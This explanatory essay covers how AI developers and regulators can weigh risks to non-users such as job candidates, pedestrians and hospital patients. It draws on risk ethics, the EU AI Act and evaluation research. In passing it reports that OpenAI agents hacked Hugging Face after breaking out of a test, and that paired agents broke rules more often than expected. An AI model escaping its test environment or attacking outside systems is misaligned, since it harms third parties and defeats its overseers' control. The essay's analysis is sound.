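# Weighing harms to non-users when deciding whether an AI system is safe to release

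## Who counts as a non-user, and how an AI release is decided

AI systems can harm people who never used them. A chatbot can produce a false accusation against a real person, a driverless car can hit a pedestrian, and a criminal can use a model that is good at breaking into computers to shut down a hospital on another continent. Whoever decides whether to release such a system has to judge the risk both to people who chose to use it and to people who did not. Philosophers of risk were working on the problem of risk to non-users by 2007, using examples from the railways. AI developers now publish long documents about how they make release decisions.

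On 3 September 2026 the American company OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that operates software much as a person does. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) describes it working across browsers, spreadsheets, websites and desktop programs and carrying out multi-step tasks. A recruitment agency might buy access and ask Astra for a shortlist. The agency is the user, and the job candidates are the people the output is about. One of them could lose an interview because of an error about a criminal conviction, and never learn why. While collecting records, Astra might also fill in a form on another company's website and overwrite a stranger's booking.

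Astra is also good at hacking. Given suitable tools and access, it can discover new weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended computer systems and work out how to attack them, with no need for step-by-step human direction, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Anyone who depends on one of those systems has a stake in who gets to use Astra and under what restrictions.

### Non-users and the risks they run

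A non-user is a person who can be affected by an AI system but did not choose to use it. The term is relative to a system, so the recruiter is a user of Astra but a non-user of whatever model her bank runs on her account. Some cases are hard to classify. A clerk whose employer makes her work with an AI agent uses the system all day but did not choose it. In that respect she is more like the job candidate than like her employer, though she can at least see what the system does.

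"Non-user" is a broader term than "bystander" or "prediction-recipient". A bystander is a non-user at risk because they are physically near the system, like a pedestrian beside a self-driving car. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), researchers at the Australian science agency CSIRO, use the wider category of "prediction-recipients", people who are directly affected by a system's decisions or predictions but do not use it themselves. This category covers patients, pedestrians and other road users. It is a poorer fit for a non-user whose bank account a thief empties with AI help, because that person receives no prediction.

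An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and is not reflected in its price. If the candidate loses the job, neither the agency's bill nor OpenAI's revenue changes. Many harms to non-users are externalities, but the two categories do not match exactly. Douglas and colleagues give the example of an AI system that designs surgical robot attachments fitted to a single patient. The patient does not use the system but is meant to benefit from the operation. The technician who 3D-prints the attachment is also a non-user, and bears the risk of a flawed design without benefiting from the operation.

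Non-users fall into four groups, and a developer can know rather different things about each before release.

- People targeted by a user, who points the system at them in order to defraud, harass or impersonate them. Their risk depends on the user's intentions as much as on the model.
- People a system describes or decides about, such as job candidates, loan applicants and patients. The user may mean them no harm at all.
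- People physically nearby, the bystanders. A robotaxi company cannot name them, but it knows which streets they walk on.
- The public exposed to a large-scale accident or attack. Nobody can say in advance who they are, and there may be millions of them.

The stranger whose booking the agent overwrote was harmed by accident and fits none of these groups well. Nobody targeted him, the output was not about him, and he was not nearby. The harm is too small for the last group unless the same mistake is repeated across thousands of websites. Agents that act on other people's systems will produce more such cases.

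Two measures of risk matter for all four groups. Individual risk is the chance, usually per year, that a particular exposed person is harmed. Collective risk is the expected number of people harmed, which is N × p if N people each face a chance p. The measures can rank systems in opposite orders. Suppose one system exposes ten million people to a one-in-a-million yearly chance of serious injury, and another exposes a hundred people to a one-in-a-hundred yearly chance. The first injures ten people a year on average and the second injures one, but each person exposed to the second faces ten thousand times the risk.

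Nuclear safety uses both kinds of test. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, reprint the International Atomic Energy Agency's principles. One requires that an activity yield an overall benefit, and another requires that no individual bear an unacceptable risk of harm. A facility that yields an overall benefit can still fail the test of individual risk.

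Neither measure reflects whether the harm comes all at once. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of a single event that injures all ten million people gives the same individual and collective risk as ten scattered injuries a year. Most people would not consider the two equivalent. Anyone assessing a model that could assist a large attack needs to report the size of the worst events as well as the average.

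### Who decides, who benefits, who is exposed

Hélène Hermansson and Sven Ove Hansson's model from the ethics of risk can describe the non-user's position. It identifies three roles in any risk: the decision-maker, the beneficiary and the risk-exposed. One person can hold two or all three roles. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) turns the model into a procedure. The analyst sorts the people concerned by role, looks for ethically troubling combinations, and then deliberates about those, weighing risk against benefit for each individual and examining how both are distributed.

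Douglas and colleagues apply the roles to AI, using a set of relationships that they take from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff.

| Relationship | Decides | Benefits | Exposed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | A | A | A | A person tries an untested tool on her own files |
| Paternalism | A | B | B | A robotaxi developer (A) and its passenger (B) |
| Guarantor | A | B | A | Microsoft (A) promises to pay the legal costs if work that users (B) make with its AI coding tool infringes copyright |
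| Negative externality | A | A | B | The developer of the surgical-design system (A) and the technician who prints the part (B) |
| Adjudication | A | B | C | A regulator (A) rules on a product that benefits some (B) and endangers others (C) |

A user comes close to filling all three roles. The recruiter benefits from Astra, suffers from its mistakes and decided to buy it. She had no say in how OpenAI built the model, which is why Douglas and colleagues classify the developer and the user under paternalism, but she can stop paying. The candidate only bears the risk. OpenAI decided to release the model, the agency decided to use it on her, and both gain. Wolff's scheme has a single decision-maker in each row, but an AI release usually has at least two, one acting after the other, and each can assume that the other has looked after the candidate.

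Douglas and colleagues judge how bad that position is using Maheshwari and Nyholm's idea of a "dominating risk imposition". A risk imposition is dominating when the exposed person depends on the decision-maker, the decision-maker holds more power, and no effective rule or procedure limits the decision-maker's ability to impose the risk. A robotaxi passenger depends on the developer but is not dominated, because the passenger chose the ride and the company is accountable to its passengers. Other road users are dominated, because they cannot keep the cars off their roads short of campaigning for a ban. That verdict seems to depend heavily on how strict the local rules are, because Douglas and colleagues accept that laws, and duties that everyone knows about, can stop dependence from turning into domination.

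Roles that come apart do not prove a wrong, either. A pedestrian gains if the robotaxi drives better than the person it replaced. Hermansson and Hansson therefore put seven questions to any distribution of risk, which Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand list in full:

1. To what extent do the exposed people benefit?
2. Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair?
3. Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair?
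4. To what extent do those who run the risk decide on it?
5. Do they have access to all the relevant information?
6. Are there exposed people whom nobody can inform or include in the decision?
7. Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure?

Most of these questions have comfortable answers for the recruiter. But the candidate benefits little, decides nothing and may not know that an AI system was involved, and the company that released it earns money from the use that puts her at risk.

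Economists call it moral hazard when someone who takes a risk for gain does not bear it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in expert opinion. In the study, 272 specialists rated 24 AI risks over three rounds and saw each other's reasons between rounds. They judged AI users and affected stakeholders the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This is good evidence that specialists see those who can act on the risks and those who get hurt as different groups, but weaker evidence about non-users in particular, since the panel also placed users on the vulnerable side.

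### From threat model to monitoring

A release decision covers whether to make a system available, to whom, and with which safeguards. It also covers wide use inside the company. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) gave an early outline of the steps for the most capable models: assess the risks, decide in advance what level of risk would be unacceptable, commit to safeguards for each level, reassess the remaining risk, be prepared to pause, and keep monitoring. Developers' documents from 2026 follow much the same order, and non-users can be left out of consideration at every step.

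Deciding whether to release a system starts with a threat model, an account of how the system could cause harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its analysis with misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend. It sets out specific pathways to harm, argues for eight claims about how likely and how containable they are, lists the argument's limitations and ends with an overall assessment of the risk. Later stages mostly examine the pathways already in the threat model. A threat model about catastrophe covers the public at large, but it omits the harm to the candidate with the false conviction unless someone adds a pathway for it.

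The developer then tests what the model can do and how it behaves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model, covers jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards), prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads), health advice, deception of users and many other topics, and includes some testing by outside evaluators. Several of these tests protect non-users indirectly, since an agent that stays within its restrictions affects fewer strangers. But the data tend to capture harms to users better than harms to non-users. The chapter on hallucinations (falsehoods that a model states confidently) measures performance in cases that users flagged, so it would include a falsehood about the candidate only if the recruiter noticed and reported it.

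Developers choose safeguards based on test results, and they may release one model in two versions with different restrictions. Anthropic offers the same underlying model to everybody as Claude Fable and, with looser restrictions, to approved organisations as Claude Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Fable's stronger safeguards as the reason the company can open it to all users. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that OpenAI planned a similar split, with a broad release of Astra in which only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power. Starting with a small group limits the number of users but does not proportionally limit the number of non-users who could be harmed, because one person with a strong hacking tool can reach millions.

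Safeguards can directly disrupt users' work. When Anthropic launched an earlier Fable model in June, it diverted queries on some topics to a weaker model. This affected under 5% of sessions on average, some of them harmless, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI's Amelia Glaese, quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (2026), warned that Astra's protections might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work". Companies hear complaints from blocked customers but not from people whom a block saved from an intrusion, because those people never learn of it, so commercial pressure favours looser safeguards. Even so, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a deliberately wide safety margin in cybersecurity, adopted because the model had become more capable, and accepts that some benign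 requests will fail.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. The decision-maker compares it with a limit, which may be a number or a standard such as "as low as reasonably practicable". At this point, a single word can summarise the risks to many people. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic moved its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents. Such a grade is useful for comparing one model with the next, but it does not show who bears the risk or how unevenly it falls. In its guidance, the UK government asked developers to define thresholds in terms of risk to all relevant stakeholders, and observed that the negative effects might fall disproportionately on particular groups. However, the guidance's list of key terms defines "users" but has no entry for people affected by a system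 they do not use.

In practice, the developer approves the release and holds two of Hansson's roles at once. The UK guidance suggests consulting outside stakeholders when setting thresholds and informing government before deployment, and a government can represent people who have no contract with the company. Approval for internal use deserves the same attention as approval for a public launch, because everyone except the company's own staff is then a non-user. A system can affect non-users before it goes on sale. For example, AsiaOne reports that OpenAI's agents hacked the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face after breaking out of a test.

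Monitoring is the last step, and it should restart the process when something changes, for instance when a model gains new tools. OpenAI promised to watch Astra's activity for signs that it had broken through its safeguards. Such monitoring can catch an agent misbehaving or an account holder who keeps asking for malware. It has trouble detecting harm when the session looks like ordinary work. The recruiter's session ends with a normal-looking shortlist, and the candidate has no account, no log of the session and no obvious place to complain.

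### Less, the same or more

A developer that considers non-users at every stage still has to decide whether a risk to a non-user counts for less than a risk to a user, the same, or more.

The argument for giving harms to non-users less weight is that a company invites its customers to rely on a product and takes their money, so it owes them warnings and care that it does not owe everyone, much as a doctor owes more to a patient than to a passer-by. The reply is that special duties to customers add to the ordinary duty not to endanger other people rather than cancel it. A release process can still give harms to non-users less weight by default, without anyone having argued for it.

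Standard risk analysis gives equal weight to equal harms, whether they fall on users or non-users. As *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* explains, it multiplies the probability of an unwanted event by a measure of how bad the event is. On this view, according to the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics*, a 1 in 10 chance of killing a person is five times worse than a 1 in 50 chance. The calculation does not account for whether that person agreed to the risk or gained from it. Its defenders can fairly regard this as impartial, since a customer's death is no smaller a loss than anyone else's.

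Those who answer "more" think the missing term matters. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous, quotes Hansson's view that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk. On this view, the right can be overridden only when the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Users can usually point to an advantage because they chose the product for one, but someone else has to show that non-users benefit. The right cannot be a veto, because every driver endangers residents who never agreed to the traffic, and forbidding all such risks would bring life to a standstill. So anyone who answers "more" still has to say how much more, and what would outweigh it.

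## Finding out which non-users could be harmed, and how badly

Nobody can weigh harms to non-users before someone has worked out who could be harmed, how many people that includes and how much they could lose. Users are fairly easy to count because they have accounts. To find non-users, the developer has to trace the system's effects beyond its users.

### From routes to numbers

A route is a causal path from something the system does to a non-user. An analyst can take every route through the same six steps:

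1. Describe the route, including anyone who acts on the system's output along the way.
2. Name the exposed group narrowly enough to count it. "Society" is too broad, but "people whose applications an agency screens with Astra" will do.
3. Estimate how many people are in the group.
4. Estimate how often the harm occurs.
5. Estimate how severe it is for the person it reaches.
6. Ask whether anyone can undo it, how quickly, and whether the victim would ever find out.

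Analysts have to identify the groups that could be harmed before counting the people in them, because a group left off the list is counted as zero. Technical standards offer some help. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard from the engineering body IEEE that includes identifying both directly and indirectly affected groups. The standard's example for self-driving cars lists pedestrians, taxi unions, urban planners, parking enforcers and disability advocates. That list mixes people who have an interest in the cars with people whom a car could kill, so the analyst still has to sort the groups by how harm could reach them.

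For a general-purpose agent like Astra, the first few rows might look like this:

| Route | Exposed group | Where a count could come from | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shortlist reports a false conviction | Job candidates | Agencies' usage logs | Yes, if the candidate finds out in time |
| The agent overwrites a booking | Customers of other companies' websites | Logs of actions on outside sites | Usually, at the cost of some time |
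| A criminal uses the model to run a scam | People the criminal can contact | Bank and police fraud reports | Partly, if a bank recovers the money |
| An attacker exploits a flaw in hospital software | Patients | Number of hospitals running the software | Not if a patient dies |

For the job candidates, the estimate is a chain of multiplications:

harm per year = uses per year × share that go wrong × chance that the error hits a non-user × severity

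Suppose an analyst has the following ranges, where each middle value is the best guess and the analyst is 90% sure that the true value lies between the low and high values.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates screened per year | 1 million | 2 million | 4 million |
| Share with a serious false statement | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Chance that the statement costs the candidate an interview | 5% | 10% | 20% |
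| Weeks of pay lost | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The middle values give 600 people harmed and 2,400 weeks of lost pay a year. Multiplying all the low values gives 50 people, and multiplying all the high values gives 7,200. That range is too wide, because three independent guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the factors are independent and each follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the 90% range for people harmed is roughly 140 to 2,600. The collective risk to report is the expected number, which is then about 900 rather than 600 because the distribution has a long upper tail.

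Independence is a strong assumption, because a busy agency may both screen more candidates and check each shortlist less carefully. The factors would then rise together and the range would widen again. The table also shows that severity is the most uncertain factor, so more research would be useful there. A survey of rejected candidates would reduce that uncertainty more cheaply than another month of model testing.

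Reversibility needs a separate entry because the calculation does not cover it. The candidate may still get the interview if she sees the false conviction and corrects it within a day, but if nobody tells her about it, the next agency may repeat the error.

This method works badly for the hospital attack because there is no historical record from which to estimate its frequency. An analyst can ask specialists for probabilities instead. In the study of 272 experts, Saeri and colleagues defined catastrophic harm as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing harm on that scale between late 2025 and late 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. With cost-effective precautions, the average estimate fell to 12%.

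These percentages summarise opinion, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. The interval they give around the 21%, from 15% to 27.5%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average and gives little indication of how far that average is from the truth. The severity scale is also rough. Its top level groups a million deaths with permanent authoritarian rule, though Saeri and colleagues concede that such rule might be closer in severity to a hundred million deaths. The estimates also cover all AI systems together, so a developer cannot use them directly in the calculation for a single release, but neither can it treat the chance as zero for lack of data.

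### What the law and the voluntary frameworks ask

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires parts of this procedure for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and Annex I lists laws on products that may contain a high-risk system, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or market it under their own name, from deployers, who use it in their work.

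*Article 9* in the European Commission's consolidated text requires providers to run a risk management process for the system's whole life. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and estimate the risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The residual risk must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system overall, though the article sets no numerical threshold.

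This wording is not limited to risks to users, so the candidate's lost interview counts. But it singles out only under-18s and "other vulnerable groups", and it does not require a list of exposed groups or their sizes. It also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A provider could read that as excluding harm that depends mostly on how carefully a recruiter checks a shortlist.

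Article 27 does ask for a list of groups, but it asks deployers. Before first using a high-risk system, they must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The European Commission's *Article 27* page sets out what it contains:

- how, for how long and how often the deployer will use the system;
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected in that specific context;
- the specific risks of harm to those groups;
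- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. These requirements nearly match the first three of the six steps, but the article does not explicitly require the deployer to assess how many people are exposed or whether the harm is reversible.

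The duty in Article 27 applies only to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A state-run job centre would have to assess a system that screens applicants, but a private recruitment agency with private clients probably would not, even though its candidates face the same risk. The article also exempts safety systems for critical infrastructure such as road traffic and electricity supply, where a failure could hurt many people who never chose the system.

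Neither article applies yet. In September 2025, *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), a critique from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, gave August 2026 as the date Article 27 would start to apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then postponed the high-risk rules. Articles 9 and 27 now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, and Article 9 applies to systems in Annex I products from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. A recruitment tool for private employers that goes on sale in November 2027 and never changes significantly could therefore stay outside Article 9 indefinitely.

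The same regulation made two substantive changes, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). First, deployers may now copy relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment into the fundamental rights assessment. This saves work where both documents concern the same people, but a data protection assessment starts from the people whose personal data the system processes, and some non-users are not among them. Second, the Commission must specify, by 2 August 2027, which Article 9 duties it will limit for products whose own safety laws give equal or better protection.

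CECU objects to Article 27's narrow scope and minimal procedural safeguards, and wants affected people to take an active part in the assessments. The Act's recital 96, which is explanatory and not binding in itself, gives some support to this. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the recital calls for deployers to identify the specific groups at risk and update the assessment when circumstances change. *Proposing PaFRIA*, a preprint that sets out a participatory version of the assessment, interprets the recital as also suggesting stakeholder involvement. When the preprint appeared, the EU's AI Office had not yet produced the questionnaire template the Act requires. Two human rights organisations have since tried to fill the gap with a practical guide, which CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide* describes as an attempt to keep the assessments from becoming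 a formality.

Two voluntary frameworks are broader. One is HUDERIA, a method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Assessors analyse the context, engage with stakeholders, assess the impacts and plan how to reduce them. They rate each impact by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability, so the method covers the later steps that Article 27 omits.

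The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, has a function called "Map". Under this function, an organisation should state why it is building the system, identify the stakeholders, and describe impacts on individuals, groups, communities and society. It should also estimate the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, using evidence such as public incident reports and feedback from outside the development team. The framework is not binding by itself, so it has no date of application.

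Ziosi and colleagues find that frameworks of this kind don't define the dimensions of assessment clearly enough, so an organisation told to consider well-being, fairness, privacy and safety may not know which to apply or how. They also find that methods for involving affected people remain limited or little used, despite evidence that involving them leads to fairer definitions of the problem. An organisation can follow the Map function in good faith and still record only "possible unfairness" to candidates, without quantifying it.

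### What a test can measure

Usage logs provide the first factor in the multiplication. Tests can provide the second, the share of uses that go wrong, but this is hard to estimate when a developer changes a safeguard shortly before release. In *AGENT-RISK*, a paper from October, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how much an organisation can learn about such a change from its existing records.

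Zhao and colleagues had an agent carry out computer tasks in a sealed test environment while a second model scored each step for risk. They recorded 7,200 runs in which nothing stopped the agent, then estimated how often it would do harm if a filter refused the riskiest steps and let it try something else. From the records alone, they could only place the rate for one filter between 10% and 45% of runs, because the records contained no example of an agent reacting to a refusal. They then reran just the runs that the filter would have interrupted, starting from saved copies of the environment, and got an estimate of 15.8%, compared with 16.5% in a live trial.

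In another of their experiments, one agent started a task and a second took over its workspace. Both agents broke the rules in four times as many runs as the product of their separate rates would predict. An assessor who tests two agents separately and multiplies their failure rates could therefore badly underestimate how often both fail together.

But "harm" in these tests means breaking a declared rule. In the airline simulation that Zhao and colleagues also used, it means changing a booking in a way that violates the airline's written policy. Such a change might cost the airline money, take a seat from another passenger or hurt nobody, and the score is the same in all three cases. So the experiments measure how often an agent misbehaves, but not how often non-users are harmed. An evaluator could get closer by comparing the bookings of every passenger outside the conversation before and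 after each run, which would show how often the agent overwrites them, at least in simulation.

Simulating the model alone cannot show what the recruiter does with a false conviction. Sociotechnical evaluation, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it, would record how often recruiters check a damaging claim, how often they tell the candidate, and what happens when a candidate disputes it. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a conceptual paper from November without experiments, proposes a partial version of this, evaluating the whole deployment, including its checks and human reviewers, instead of the model's benchmark score. It also cites evidence that reviewers, including experts, rely too heavily on automated suggestions. An analyst who assumes that the recruiter will catch most errors therefore needs data to support that assumption.

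Developers' frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds, levels of model performance that trigger extra safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues consider these thresholds poorly suited to harms that model performance does not reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights. For example, testing how well Astra finds security flaws helps assess the hospital route but not the shortlist.

### How an estimate loses people

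Feedback buttons collect reports only from users, and a recruiter who believes an AI system's false claim that a candidate has a criminal conviction has no reason to report it. Feedback is therefore most likely to miss the most convincing errors, which are the ones that lose candidates an interview. A developer can correct for this by checking a random sample of outputs against the facts and letting people without an account submit complaints.

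Averages can hide a small group at high risk. Suppose the 2 million screenings cover 500,000 people, and 600 of them lose an interview because of an error. The average individual risk is about 1 in 830 a year. Now suppose that half of the 600 come from a group of 5,000 people who share a name with someone convicted of a crime. Their risk is 6% a year, about a hundred times that of everyone else. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this problem, because its failure probabilities are averages over all requests. They therefore require any cap on the probability of a serious failure to hold for each affected group separately. This protects a group only if assessors think to check it. Many would break the results down by sex and ethnicity, but fewer would think of people who share a name with someone convicted of a crime.

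Cost calculations can also leave out non-users. Abbas and colleagues add up the cost of running a system, of retries and of human review, then add p × L for each type of failure, where p is its probability and L is the loss it causes. They warn that if L includes only the operator's refunds, fines and legal exposure, the calculation omits harm to everyone else. A deployment can then look efficient because the people it harms are cheap to compensate or have no claim.

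With the middle values above, the chance that a screening wrongly denies a candidate an interview is 3 in 10,000. The agency pays nothing when that happens, so its L is zero. If the candidate loses four weeks' pay at $1,000 a week, the candidate's expected loss is $1.20 per screening. A tool that saves the agency $1 per screening is therefore profitable for the agency but makes a net loss once the candidate's loss is included.

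The $1.20 figure can also be challenged, because another applicant probably got the interview and that applicant's gain offsets some of the loss. When a payment only moves money between people, Abbas and colleagues count just the net damage, and someone who applied the same reasoning to jobs could shrink the figure towards zero. The smaller figure would not make the candidate any better off, which is a good reason to report individual risk beside any total. For harms to people who did not accept the risk, Abbas and colleagues by default limit the probability of harm instead of putting a price on it, a choice that is already part of weighing harms against benefits.

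Whoever fills in these numbers can usually tell which ones favour approval. Zhao and colleagues admit that an organisation using their method could choose a definition of loss, or a margin of error, that gets its change approved. They propose that the organisation name the affected parties and declare its definitions and decision rule before seeing any results. Abbas and colleagues say that the operator should not set the losses and limits alone. Regulators, independent overseers or the communities at risk can supply them, and the operator should at least publish them with reasons. Declaring a loss in advance stops an organisation from adjusting it afterwards, but doesn't help a candidate whose loss was left out from the start, so the proposal from Abbas and colleagues seems more important for non-users.

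### Who should do the estimating

Saeri and colleagues' study of 272 experts, which used the Delphi method of repeated anonymous rounds, also gives some evidence about who should do this work. The experts rated seven kinds of actor on two five-point scales, one for vulnerability to each risk and one for responsibility for addressing it. The category closest to non-users was "affected stakeholders", which includes members of the public, consumers and employees subject to AI decisions, whether or not they use the system directly.

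The panel gave affected stakeholders median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all 24 risks, and responsibility ratings of 2 or 3 for most of them. It rated developers of general-purpose AI 3 or 4 for vulnerability, largely because of lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputation, and 4 or 5 for responsibility. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 or 5 for responsibility. The companies that supply computing power and data scored only 2 for vulnerability on most risks, and the panel rated their responsibility comparatively low.

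The experts agreed most about the extremes. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus when 90% of the panel fell within one point of the median. Of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings, 81% met that threshold, compared with only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones.

The definition of vulnerability fits some non-users badly. It combines sensitivity to harm with exposure, which is the extent to which an actor's people, operations and assets interact with AI systems or depend on them. A patient in the hospital that an attacker shuts down may not interact with AI systems or depend on them. If the experts applied the definition literally, their ratings understate the risk to people with little connection to AI systems.

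One panellist attributed the low responsibility scores to affected stakeholders' lack of agency and leverage to reduce the risk, and said that holding them responsible would misplace accountability. This is a good reason not to expect job candidates to police recruitment software. But candidates still have information a developer needs to estimate the harm, such as how long it takes to get a false conviction removed from a file and how many jobs they lost in the meantime.

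## Whether people who never used the system can be said to consent

Consent can make it acceptable to do something to a person that would otherwise wrong them. Surgery, for example, is an assault if the patient is unwilling, even if it does the patient good. If job candidates, pedestrians and hospital patients could consent to an AI release in a similar way, the developer would have much less to justify.

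Medical consent works because a doctor explains what could go wrong and the patient can refuse and go home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that this gives a single non-expert a veto, even against the will of many other people. One reason to accept this veto is that patients care about different things. A violinist may refuse a hand operation that most people would agree to, and the surgeon should not overrule her.

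Users of AI give only a weak form of consent. The recruiter probably clicked through Astra's terms without reading them, and TDWI's *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent* (2023) notes that app licences protect the developer rather than the user. But she knows that she is using Astra, and she can stop. The candidate does not know that the recruiter is using it, and can avoid AI screening only by not applying for jobs.

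*Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) describes informed consent as a proposed way to make technological risks legitimate. *Informed Consent Out of Context* (Hansson, 2006) argues that attempts to transfer it from medicine to affected groups fail. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) explains the difficulty. If every affected person has a veto, almost no large project can go ahead. With anything less, some people face the risk without a right to opt out, which Hansson does not consider informed consent. Anyone who wants to appeal to consent therefore needs a substitute for informed consent.

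### Substitutes for consent

Tacit consent is the oldest idea that might apply to non-users. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that someone who merely travels on a country's highways tacitly consents to its government. By similar reasoning, a person who benefits from a modern city's deliveries and hospitals accepts the ordinary risks of the technology behind them. David Hume replied to Locke that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep does not consent to the captain's rule by staying on board, because he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Avoiding AI systems can be similarly impractical, since few job applicants can afford to stop applying and a patient cannot easily find out what software a hospital runs.

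Burri (2020) argues in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm* that people's responsibility for choosing to impose a risk justifies making them bear the burdens of that choice only if they knew about those burdens and chose under conditions of real equality of opportunity. It would be odd to set a lower standard for holding non-users to a choice they never noticed making.

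Silence can still count as agreement if everyone knows what it means and objecting is easy and carries little penalty. A recruitment agency could tell candidates about Astra and let them ask for a human reader without hurting their chances. That would come close to real consent, but no comparable arrangement exists for pedestrians or for the patients of a hospital that a criminal might attack.

Hypothetical consent is the consent people would give if asked. Doctors rely on it when they operate on an unconscious patient, who cannot be asked but would presumably want to live. An agency, however, can ask its candidates and may simply prefer not to. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected more generally that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all. Defenders of hypothetical consent can concede this and use the idea to test whether a risk is justifiable to the person who bears it.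 The justification then depends on the reasons for and against the risk, without any claim that the person agreed.

People also sell their consent, for example when they take a dangerous job for higher pay, so a developer might offer non-users money. However, people can sell their consent only if they are able to refuse. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) imagines a plainly unacceptable rule that lets anyone point a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs and pull the trigger, provided that they pay in full for any injury. Money also cannot make up for a death, and *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* argues that it can be wrong to risk even repairable harm if the damage exceeds what anyone could realistically repair. A developer whose model could help an attacker shut down hundreds of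 hospitals at once might well be in that position.

The reply is that compensation can matter even if it doesn't amount to consent. If a van breaks a shopkeeper's window, and the van's owner replaces it and pays for her lost trade, she has little left to complain about, even though she never agreed to the damage.

Collective consent, through legislation or public deliberation, suits technologies that affect everyone. Elected representatives can study risks that individuals don't have time to study, and they can attach conditions to their approval. But a majority can approve a risk that falls mostly on a minority, whereas medical consent lets one person refuse a risk even if everyone else would accept it. The US Congress also doesn't represent a patient in Kenya whose hospital runs the vulnerable software. Citizens' assemblies, in which a small group chosen by lot hears evidence and deliberates,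 may reach better-informed conclusions, but the rest of the public did not consent to those either.

Defenders of legislation can argue that it could make a release legitimate without everyone's consent. Taxes bind people who voted against them, and most people find this fair as long as the losing side had a say, keeps its basic rights and can try again at the next election. Legislation could authorize the release of an AI system on the same terms. This seems the most promising substitute for consent when the risks fall on the general public, though people abroad would still need representation through treaties or some other means.

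### The problem of paralysis

If none of these substitutes amounts to consent, it might seem that every risk to a non-user wrongs that person. Russian roulette gives this idea some support, since someone who plays it on a sleeping man wrongs him even if the gun doesn't fire and he never finds out. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, Smith (2024) notes that many philosophers accept a right against being put at risk. In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) summarise the reasoning of one of them, John Oberdiek, who compares imposing a risk with laying death traps in someone's path. Even if she never steps on one, she has fewer safe ways to go.

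Unfortunately, almost everything people do puts somebody at risk. Smith's example is making toast, which has a tiny chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. The argument runs like this:

1. Everyone has a right that nobody exposes them to risk without their consent.
2. It is always wrong to infringe a right.
3. Driving, making toast and most other activities expose someone to risk without consent.
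4. So driving, making toast and most other activities are wrong.

Nobody accepts the conclusion, so defenders of the right have to change a premise. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two ways to do this. The first limits the right to risks above a threshold. The second allows other reasons to override the right, but then imposes a duty to compensate. Holm finds significant practical problems with both.

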